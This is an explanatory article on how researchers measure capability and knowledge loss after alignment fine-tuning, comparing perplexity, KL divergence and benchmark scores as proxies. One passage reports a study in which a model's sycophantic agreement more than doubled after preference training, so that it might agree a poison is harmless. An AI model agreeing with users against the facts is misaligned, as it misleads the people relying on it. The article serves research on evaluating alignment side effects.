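# Choosing Proxies for Capability and Knowledge Loss after Alignment Fine-Tuning

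## What can alignment fine-tuning take away from a model?

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. Then, in alignment fine-tuning, they train it on far less data to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and refuse some harmful requests. This second round can also make the model worse at things it used to do well. Researchers call that loss, together with the other downsides of making a model safe, the "alignment tax".

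Researchers can't read a list of facts off a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so they use proxies, or indirect measurements, to find out what the model has lost. A wrong answer after fine-tuning may mean that the model has lost a fact, or only that it has stopped giving it. This difference matters a great deal for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and for the knowledge a model needs to notice that someone is trying to make one. For most other facts, it hardly matters to anyone but the developer.

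### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token of a text, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most of what a model knows about the world comes from this stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of one model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by shorter runs on selected material such as mathematics and code. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

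Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage as training on pairs of prompts and responses, from which the model learns to follow instructions and format its answers well.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and r for the probability that the same model gave to it when this stage began. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, set out the loss for one pair in this form:

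loss = −log σ(β · m), where m = log(p(chosen) / r(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / r(rejected))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The formula has no term for facts or skills outside the pairs, so any change to them is a side effect.

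In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the score comes from a second model trained to predict human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Newer recipes add a stage with verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule checks the answer. Alignment fine-tuning uses little data compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, uses 2.1 million supervised examples and then 150,000 preference pairs.

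Loss can only be defined relative to a reference model, the model as it was before the fine-tuning step under study. Kim and colleagues define forgetting as the reference model's average score over a set of benchmarks minus the fine-tuned model's. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax the same way, with the pretrained model as the reference.

The measured loss can depend on which model is used as the reference. If supervised fine-tuning damages a skill and the researcher uses the supervised model as the reference for RLHF, the comparison will miss that damage. A raw pretrained model may fail a question only because it doesn't treat it as a question, so later gains in instruction-following can hide a real loss of knowledge. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven already aligned models further on legal and medical data and found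 that instruction tuning caused the most drift. DPO caused less, and when it followed instruction tuning, it recovered part of what had been lost. Comparing only the first and last versions would have merged these two effects, which is another reason to measure changes after each stage.

### Erased, hidden or withheld

Suppose a model used to answer correctly that swallowing methanol, a common solvent, can cause blindness. After fine-tuning, it no longer gives that answer. There are three possible explanations.

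A fact that a model no longer gives after fine-tuning may be *erased*, *hidden* or *withheld*. If it is erased, the parameters no longer store it, so no wording of the question will recover it and the model would have to learn it again from scratch. If it is hidden, the parameters still store it, but the ordinary question does not elicit it, although the opening lines of a toxicology article might. If it is withheld, the model could answer the question as the user typed it, but produces something else, such as a refusal or a vague suggestion to consult a professional.

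All three states produce the same test score. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the hidden one occurs, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when shown the original passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the relation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without step-by-step reasoning, could not recall 25–33% of them. Across the models in the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not give directly. A wrong answer therefore does not reliably show that a model lacks the fact. The study did not compare these models with their earlier versions, however, so it does not show whether fine-tuning hid any facts.

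Thede and colleagues' tests distinguish what a model can do under ideal prompting from what it does by default, and the withheld state depends on this distinction. Refusal is the obvious case of a changed default, and sycophancy is a less obvious one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training stages. Its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Such a model may agree with a user who insists that methanol is harmless. A grader would mark that answer wrong, although the fact that methanol is toxic could still be intact in the model.

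A popular view, the shallow alignment hypothesis, holds that some kinds of fine-tuning change refusals and surface behaviour more readily than they change knowledge and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, finds evidence compatible with this in selected models and settings, but nothing establishing that fine-tuning affects only style. I would treat withholding only as a reasonable first guess about a model that has just learned to refuse. The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest, because in practice "erased" means that no method anyone has tried has brought the knowledge back.

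### Two aims that need opposite results

Developers want to remove some knowledge from models. The usual example is a working route to a chemical or biological weapon, and methods called unlearning aim to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Developers also want to keep the knowledge and reasoning a model uses to recognise harm. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) says that a harmless model should refuse to help build a bomb and, ideally, recognise disguised requests for such help. A model that doesn't know which substances are poisonous will not spot a disguised request for a poison. The paper also says that an honest model should be calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

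Whether it is better for knowledge to be withheld, hidden or erased depends on which of the two aims it affects. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train away the refusals and get at withheld weapons knowledge. Hidden knowledge is somewhat better protected, though a determined user may find a prompt that retrieves it. Hiding knowledge that protects people is nearly as bad as erasing it, because the model has to recall it unprompted in ordinary conversation.

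It is also harder to prove that knowledge is gone than that it survived. A few correct answers that are too specific to be guesses are good evidence that it survived, but no number of wrong answers proves that it is gone, since the next prompt may succeed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the general point that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research must show what a system cannot be made to do. The same paper argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule those out.

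This is why the direction of a proxy's error matters. A test that counts every refusal as missing knowledge overstates loss. A developer who uses it to check whether weapons knowledge is gone will be falsely reassured, and may publish a model whose dangerous knowledge one round of retraining could restore. If the developer uses the same test to check whether the model can still recognise poisons, they may abandon a useful safety step because of a loss that never happened.

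A proxy can understate loss if, for example, it averages over so many subjects that losing one barely changes the score. Such a proxy would make successful unlearning look like a failure, and the developer might continue and damage more of the model. It would also hide a narrow but important gap in the model's ability to recognise harm. Calling a proxy "conservative" therefore makes sense only if we say which aim it serves.

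### A short history of the alignment tax

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term originally covered any extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's entry lists developer time, extra computation and decreased performance, but only decreased performance is relevant here. According to the EA Forum's entry, Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax, which were to get people to pay it or to reduce it.

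Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, made an early attempt to measure capability loss from alignment in language models. As a mild intervention, they placed 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before the user's text, or fine-tuned the model to behave as though those conversations were there. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, scores fell slightly, and the drop did not depend much on model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions moved the score much more than the alignment prompt did, which is an early example of a proxy reacting to something other than the loss it is meant to measure. They also warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

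The next year, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported losses in capability after alignment fine-tuning. The team made InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 by supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But RLHF lowered scores below GPT-3's on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates that raised the probability of pretraining text reversed much of the decline. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on the other three.

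They also tried the simpler remedy of strengthening RLHF's existing penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, in this case the supervised one. This cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on SQuAD or DROP. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference gave similar results. In that experiment at least, keeping a model close to its reference was a poor way to preserve the reference's abilities.

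Ouyang and colleagues cared about the alignment tax because developers might not adopt a technique that reduces a model's capabilities too much, and would then have an incentive to use capable but unaligned models.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied the trade-off in more detail on OpenLLaMA-3B. They first tuned the model to follow instructions and used the result as their reference. For RLHF, they had the model write 32 responses to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the highest-reward response to each, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense question answering rose at first and then fell.

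The remedy that worked best was simply averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF. This gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly all the other methods tested, including early stopping and penalties on parameter change. Replaying pretraining text, even in four times the quantity of the RLHF data, beat averaging only on reading comprehension. Averaging recovered lost ability but did not eliminate the alignment tax. The recovery is also weak evidence about whether fine-tuning erased a skill, because the average includes the old parameters and the skill may come from them rather than from anything the fine-tuned model kept.

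The models in these three studies are small or old, so their figures are not good estimates of how much capability a current system would lose through alignment. Researchers are still studying that loss, and they disagree about how much safety training weakens reasoning models. Kim and colleagues sorted preference pairs by how strongly the reference model already favoured one response over the other, and trained on each group separately. Pairs with little prior preference produced a forgetting score of 0.08, while a group with much stronger preferences produced 0.84, about ten times as much. The gain in alignment was 3.33 in both cases. This result fits the view in *EvalSafetyGap* that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sensibly adds that capability loss should be compared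 at a fixed level of safety, since a method can otherwise appear to preserve capability only because it did little to improve safety.

### Four proxies

Most of the evidence in this history consists of benchmark scores. The model answers the same test questions before and after fine-tuning, and the researcher compares the results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and a lower value means better prediction. Measures of representational similarity compare the internal activations of the original and fine-tuned models, which are the numbers each computes on the way to an output, on the same input. Behavioural probes are prompts written to elicit one piece of knowledge or one disposition, such as whether the model will name methanol's hazard when a worried parent asks.

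Any of these measures could stay the same while another changes. When researchers run them on the same pair of models, do the results show the same losses from fine-tuning?

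## Do perplexity and distance from the original model track what was lost?

Perplexity is the easiest of these proxies to measure. It requires only the two models and some text, with no questions to write or answers to mark. KL divergence, which compares the two models' output probabilities directly, is almost as easy. Both measures reduce the whole change to one average, so they are poor at detecting the loss of a particular piece of knowledge.

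### The averaging problem

For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

The sum runs over every token in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on each token is its negative log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts as well, on average, as one that chooses evenly among ten tokens at every step. Its average loss is log 10, or about 2.30 nats.

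Suppose a reference model has a perplexity of 10.00 on a million-token text, and 200 of those tokens depend on knowing that methanol can cause blindness. Fine-tuning then erases the fact. The loss on each of the 200 tokens rises by 6 nats, so the model gives the right word about one four-hundredth of its former probability. Averaged over all million tokens, the increase is only 0.0012 nats per token, which raises perplexity from 10.00 to 10.012.

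Suppose instead that fine-tuning erases nothing and only makes the model expect slightly chattier prose. The loss on every token rises by 0.03 nats, a 3% drop in probability, and perplexity rises to 10.30. This harmless shift adds 25 times as much loss as the erased fact did. A developer who used perplexity to measure lost knowledge would worry about this model and accept the one that had lost the fact. Perplexity after unlearning would also be about the same whether or not the fact was gone.

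Scoring only the 200 tokens that carry the fact would solve this particular problem, because perplexity on them would rise about 400-fold. But someone would first have to choose a fact and find the tokens that depend on it, which makes the measure more like a test question than a general check.

A long text can likewise contain a plain error that barely changes its perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task in which a model must repeat a string of zeros and ones. The theorem covers most transformers, the design behind today's language models, when the model always writes its most probable token. If such a model can confidently copy one string correctly however long the string grows, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. If the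 model is completely certain of the first string, its perplexity on the second approaches 1, the score for perfect prediction.

The proof starts from an earlier result that changing a tiny fraction of a long input barely changes a transformer's output probabilities. If the string that the model copies well is long enough, flipping one bit hardly changes the model's predictions, so it writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That mistake adds a limited amount of loss, which perplexity divides by the length of the string, so the mistake counts less as the string gets longer.

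Veličković and colleagues saw the effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They asked it to copy a row of zeros, and then the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows grew, the probability of a correct second copy fell sharply while the two perplexities moved closer together. The curves were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its turn early. The theorem doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary prose, and copying is a different skill from recalling facts. But it does show that low perplexity on a long text doesn't prove the model got every important token right.

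Their second objection applies even to a single prediction, where there is nothing to average over. Perplexity mixes how often a model is right with how confident it is. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with confidence c in the answer it favours, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its average loss is

−a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

The logarithm is very steep near zero, so a confident mistake raises perplexity far more than a hesitant one. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 80% to 85% but confidence from 80% to 99%, perplexity worsens from 1.65 to 2.01. Perplexity can also improve when accuracy falls. If accuracy drops from 80% to 75% while confidence rises from 60% to 80%, perplexity improves from 1.81 to 1.77.

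To see how often this happens in practice, they trained a small transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to which copies were more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, eight times as long as the longest in training, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident. Encyclopedia articles are much less unfamiliar to a model last trained on dialogues than those long strings were to the transformer. The same fault could still distort a comparison made before and after alignment fine-tuning, but we can't estimate by how much from a toy task.

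### Chat models on encyclopedia text

The style shift in the invented example was 0.03 nats per token, but a real one can be much larger. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) measured the perplexity of Llama-2-7b on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It was 12.66 for the base model and 17.04 for the chat version, a difference of about 0.30 nats per token, or ten times the shift in the example.

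Further fine-tuning suggests that at least some of the gap in Wikipedia perplexity between the base and chat models had a cause other than lost encyclopedic knowledge. Brown and McIlroy fine-tuned both models on about 12,000 exam questions, in two formats, to make them less sensitive to the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. The base model's perplexity on Wikipedia rose very slightly, to 12.76 and 12.81, while the chat model's fell to 15.36 and 15.85. Measured in nats, this closed between a quarter and a third of the gap.

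The exam questions may have taught the model a few facts that also appear in Wikipedia, but hardly enough to explain an improvement of this size. Brown and McIlroy suggest that the extra training may have undone some of the instruction tuning. If so, part of the chat model's poor score came from a tendency to predict assistant-like text, which weakened as soon as the training changed. The rest of the gap is unexplained and could include real losses that the perplexity figures would not reveal. Llama 2 is also old, and newer training recipes may produce a larger or smaller gap.

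Other evidence also suggests that instruction tuning changes style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the style of human texts with the output of base and instruction-tuned models. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts best overall. For some texts the instruction-tuned version failed completely, and its outputs had nearly the same stylistic values where the human texts varied. A model that has shifted towards one style will have slightly higher perplexity on most other writing, whether or not it has lost knowledge of the subject.

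Researchers also use "perplexity" for a different measure, how poorly one model predicts text that another wrote. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored generated text this way, and some of its lowest perplexities were for a repetitive passage and one in very simple language. The highest was for a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher because they wrote shorter texts with a richer vocabulary. This kind of perplexity has even less to do with lost knowledge than perplexity on a fixed text does.

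Perplexity figures from different papers are rarely comparable either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's perplexity of 7.22 on WikiText, from one of the studies below, can't be compared directly with Llama 2's 17.04 because the two models split text into tokens differently. Perplexity also falls when a model is given more of the preceding text. Only the change in perplexity between a model and its own reference, on the same text and with the same settings, is evidence of what fine-tuning did.

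### When perplexity does follow ability

There is still a good case for perplexity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on what they call the perplexity–capability correspondence, the finding that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. They credit it to a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which it held across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and even tokenizer.

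Lourie and colleagues checked whether pretraining loss corresponds to accuracy in the same way for two versions of the transformer, which place a stabilising step at different points. They trained hundreds of small models of each version, with 4 to 134 million parameters, and plotted accuracy on simple tests, such as grade-school science questions, against loss. The points from both versions fell along the same trend, so model designers can compare designs by loss alone, even for abilities that nobody can predict in advance.

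Lourie and colleagues say that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and fine-tuning changes the data. This might matter because loss also depends on how well a model is adapted to the kind of text it is tested on. Two models pretrained on the same text are both adapted to it, so the one with the lower loss has probably learned more grammar, more facts or better reasoning. But a fine-tuned model was most recently trained on dialogues. Its loss on Wikipedia can rise because it now predicts a different kind of text, or fall because a later training stage included something like Wikipedia, even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

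Mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, partly preserves the condition. Perplexity may therefore be more informative for models trained that way, but this is a guess that the comparison of small pretrained models does not test.

Compression is a useful middle case because it damages a model's parameters without training it on a new kind of text. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compresses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six methods. Four store the parameters with fewer bits, and two, SparseGPT and Wanda, set half of the parameters to zero. The paper measures perplexity on WikiText and then tests every version on financial tasks. The last two columns give the average points lost.

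| Version | Perplexity | Lost on classification | Lost on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

For classification, such as judging whether a sentence about a company is positive, perplexity ranked all six methods correctly. For numerical questions, which often require calculations from reports and tables, it misranked GPTQ, which had better perplexity than AWQ but lost three times as many points. One possible reason is that GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to adjust the parameters. The sample here came from WikiText, the same source as the perplexity test, so GPTQ may have specifically protected what that test measures.

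Perplexity separated severe damage from mild damage well in this study, despite misplacing one method, but it did not show which abilities were lost. A reader could not tell from the 0.27-point difference in perplexity between GPTQ and the uncompressed model that classification was nearly intact while numerical accuracy had fallen by 5.5 points. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend testing each kind of task separately.

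The relationship was much weaker in a study that did change the training text. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) continued the next-token training of Llama-3-8B on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments. In some versions, they added copies of sentences with a noun, verb or adjective swapped for a related word, so that "the tired coach ran home" might become "the tired trainer ran home". They compared each model with an otherwise identical one trained on repeated copies of the original sentences, and tested whether larger improvements in perplexity went with larger improvements on seven classification tasks.

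Perplexity tracked task gains only loosely. The correlation was 0.38 when a language model chose the replacement words in context and 0.30 when they came from a dictionary, though the second figure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.096). Perplexity therefore accounted for about 14% and 9% of the variation in task gains. Some models improved on one measure and got worse on the other. For instance, replacing verbs in the scientific abstracts made perplexity worse on average but raised task accuracy by 4.5 points with broader terms and 2.2 points with synonyms.

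Iyer and Shani continued pretraining models on altered sentences and did not train them on preferences or refusals. They also fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it, so their scores reflect both what a model already knew and how well it adapts. Both points limit how far the results apply to alignment. The study is still a fair example of how quickly perplexity loses its value for comparing models trained on different text.

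Removing half of a model's parameters with SparseGPT raised its perplexity by 33% and lowered its score on numerical questions by 18 points. Chat training raised Llama 2's perplexity by a similar amount, 35% above its base version's, but some of that rise disappeared after a short course of exam questions. The percentage increase alone therefore can't distinguish the chat model from the one that lost half its parameters.

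### Distance measured on the fine-tuning prompts

KL divergence avoids one weakness of perplexity, because it compares the model with its own reference instead of with a text that somebody else wrote. For a given prompt, write r(y) for the reference model's probability of a response y and p(y) for the fine-tuned model's. The forward version is

KL = Σ r(y) · log(r(y) / p(y))

where the sum covers every possible response. Researchers then average it over many prompts. The result equals the extra loss that the fine-tuned model has, on average, on responses that the reference model wrote. It is zero only if the two models agree completely, and it grows large when the fine-tuned model gives very little probability to things that the reference model often said. Reverse KL swaps the roles of the two models.

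Fine-tuning can move a model away from the reference model in KL without any loss of knowledge. Suppose the reference model divides its probability equally between two correct wordings of an answer, and the fine-tuned model gives one 90% and the other 10%. Forward KL is then 0.51 nats, even though both models always answer correctly.

It is therefore surprising how well KL predicted forgetting in some experiments. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) set out to explain why reinforcement learning seemed to damage old skills less than supervised fine-tuning did. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models, using both methods and many settings. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and included no penalty for moving away from the reference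 model. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming.

Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost substantially more of the old ability, most clearly when the new task was mathematics. The same contrast appeared in a robot-control model. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters led to the same trade-off as in the 3-billion-parameter model.

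The team then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of which method caused it. Training hundreds of language models to completion would have cost too much, so they built a toy version. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different patterns of answers can therefore be fully correct, much as many different sentences can answer a question correctly.

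They first trained the network on this task and on recognising pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. They counted any drop in accuracy on clothing as forgetting. Each fine-tuning method produced about 500 models, including versions saved partway through training. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a curve relating it to forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

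| Predictor in the toy task | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Size of the change in parameters, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Reverse KL tracked forgetting nearly as well as forward KL, so Shenfeld and colleagues overstate when they write that no rival approached forward KL. Their claim is fair for measures of change inside the network. Parameters sometimes changed a lot without any forgetting, and forgetting sometimes followed very small changes. The relationship between activation change and forgetting differed by training method, so the same amount of change could mean different amounts of forgetting. A separate measure of representational similarity did distinguish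 supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning in the language models.

The team also ruled out sparse updates as the reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's parameters, but the team traced this to rounding, because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number format. Models trained with 32-bit numbers performed identically, and their updates were not sparse.

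A third factor could still explain this correlation by affecting both KL and forgetting, so the team tested it by intervention. For each picture in the toy task, they calculated the distribution over correct answers that was closest to the network's existing output distribution. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it forgot no more than its teacher for the same gain. Forgetting depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

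This also plausibly explains why reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point. The model learns only from its own responses, which it was already fairly likely to give. The team proved that if it keeps only the correct responses and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, the result is the closest distribution to the original, by reverse KL, that is always correct. Supervised examples come from another writer and can pull the model much further. An experiment with four training methods on the chemistry task supports this explanation, because the two in which the model learned from its own responses caused less forgetting. Whether a method also trained on wrong answers made little difference.

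For the language models themselves, R² was 0.71, which is strong for so simple a measure but leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. The team attribute the rest to noise in their estimates and note that the errors of the fit average zero. The errors of an ordinary least-squares curve always average zero, so this is no evidence that the remainder is only noise. The team compared the measure with rival predictors only on the toy task, so one of them may do better in a large model.

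Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a shift on the new task disturbs old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. It also may not hold for alignment, because all of their training rewarded or demonstrated correct performance. Refusal training deliberately moves a model's responses a long way on certain prompts, and each nat of that movement may not disturb as much old knowledge as a nat of movement in mathematics.

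### A less favourable test

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (February 2026) tried the same predictor in a different setting in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They further trained models that had already been through alignment fine-tuning, using two sets of documents: 5,000 invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew, and 3,226 biomedical documents. They measured KL per token on the training documents and compared it with the drop in two skills, following instructions and solving hard mathematics problems.

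| Model and documents | Correlation of KL with loss in instruction-following | Correlation of KL with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news stories, models that had moved further from the original also tended to forget more, with a moderate correlation. On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were in the opposite direction. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that this challenges the claim that KL is a strong predictor of forgetting, but they warn that each correlation is based on only six models.

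That warning matters more than the fact that some correlations are negative. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to differ significantly from zero on a conventional test, and none of these, positive or negative, comes close. The setting is also different, because *RL's Razor* trained models to answer prompts and this study trained them to absorb documents. To learn a news story that contradicts an old belief, a model has to change its predictions on that story. Some of the measured distance is therefore successful learning, and methods that teach the model more may move it further from the original without causing more forgetting. The study shows that a developer with six candidate models can't count on KL to rank them, but it does not overturn a relationship that the earlier work found across many more training runs.

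Penalizing KL divergence from the original model also gave mixed results. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added such a penalty, it prevented most of the forgetting in Qwen-2.5-3B on the news stories. The instruction-following score fell from 72.7 to 70.0, compared with 64.4 without the penalty. The penalty barely helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 27.6 with it and to 24.5 without it. Ouyang and colleagues had similar trouble with the KL penalty on InstructGPT.

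Their own method uses KL differently, training the model to predict a sentence as a frozen copy of itself would after reading the earlier part of the document. At the highest learning rate they tried with Qwen-2.5-7B, the model lost 8.4 points of instruction-following, compared with 14.9 under ordinary fine-tuning, and learned more of the news. Staying close to the original model's way of writing does seem to protect some of the model's abilities, but how much depends on where the researcher measures closeness and what the model is trained to learn.

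### Which knowledge went

The same study shows that even a perfect correlation would leave out differences between abilities. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 25 points in mathematics, 15 in instruction-following, about 5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 2 on a test of graduate-level science. It gained 1 point on a test of multi-step reasoning. Qwen3-8B gained more than 6 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks but lost about 8 on MMLU-Pro and 8 in mathematics. Each model has only one KL value on its training documents, and a single number cannot describe both the gains and the losses.

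The skills that had improved most during the original post-training fell most afterwards, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues interpret this as a drift back towards the pretrained model. Models also learn refusals late in training, so further training may weaken them early, though the study did not test that. Distance from the post-trained model does not show the direction of the drift. Measuring distance from the pretrained model as well might help, since a reverting model should move closer to it.

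Refusals can also raise KL as much as forgetting does. Suppose the reference model starts its answer to a question about methanol with the word "Methanol" 90% of the time. After safety training, it does so 0.1% of the time and nearly always starts with an apology. That first word alone contributes almost 6 nats, about as much as each token lost in the earlier example, where fine-tuning erased the fact. Here the model may have lost no knowledge.

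Averaging KL over prompts removes the remaining detail. Suppose ten of a thousand prompts concern poisons. One fine-tuned model has lost the answers to those ten, and its KL from the original model is 5 nats on each. A second retains the answers but refuses to give them, and its KL is also 5 nats on each. A third answers all thousand correctly in slightly different words, with a KL of 0.05 nats on every prompt. All three have an average KL of 0.05 nats. Testing them on questions with known answers would distinguish the third model but give the first two the same score.

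## Can benchmark scores hold steady while knowledge is lost?

A benchmark avoids two weaknesses of perplexity and KL divergence, because each question tests something specific and a correct answer can still count if it is worded differently. But researchers usually report only the average score, which can stay almost the same even when a model gets many questions wrong that it used to get right. The score also depends on how the researcher asks the questions and reads the answers, so it can fall sharply even when the model has lost nothing.

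### What an average leaves out

Most papers measure forgetting as a fall in average accuracy. Kim and colleagues still did so in August 2026, using five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), IFEval (following explicit instructions), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on a full set of preference pairs about harmlessness, its average fell from 76.9 to 71.4. Training on a random 5% of the pairs lowered the average by only 1.1 points and raised the model's agreement with human preferences by 7.0 points, compared with 8.7 for the full set.

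This is useful to a developer deciding how much preference data to use, but it doesn't show what the model lost. Each benchmark makes up a fifth of the average, so a fall of 5.4 points could mean 5.4 points on every benchmark or 27 points on one. A gain in instruction-following could also cancel an equal loss on the exam questions. Kim and colleagues also publish the separate scores.

Gains can also offset losses within a single benchmark. If a model forgets the answers to five questions about poisons and learns the answers to five about contract law, its score stays the same.

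A benchmark score can hold steady when a model fails some questions it used to pass and passes as many that it used to fail. For some abilities, this hardly matters. One long multiplication is about as good a sample of arithmetic as another, so a model that now fails one and passes a different one has probably not changed much. Facts are different, because learning a point of contract law doesn't make up for forgetting that methanol is poisonous.

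### Counting each answer

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and instead compares the reference and fine-tuned models question by question. Item-level forgetting is the share of all questions that the reference model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model answers wrongly. Backward transfer is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right. The change in average accuracy equals backward transfer minus forgetting, so it can be near zero even when both are large.

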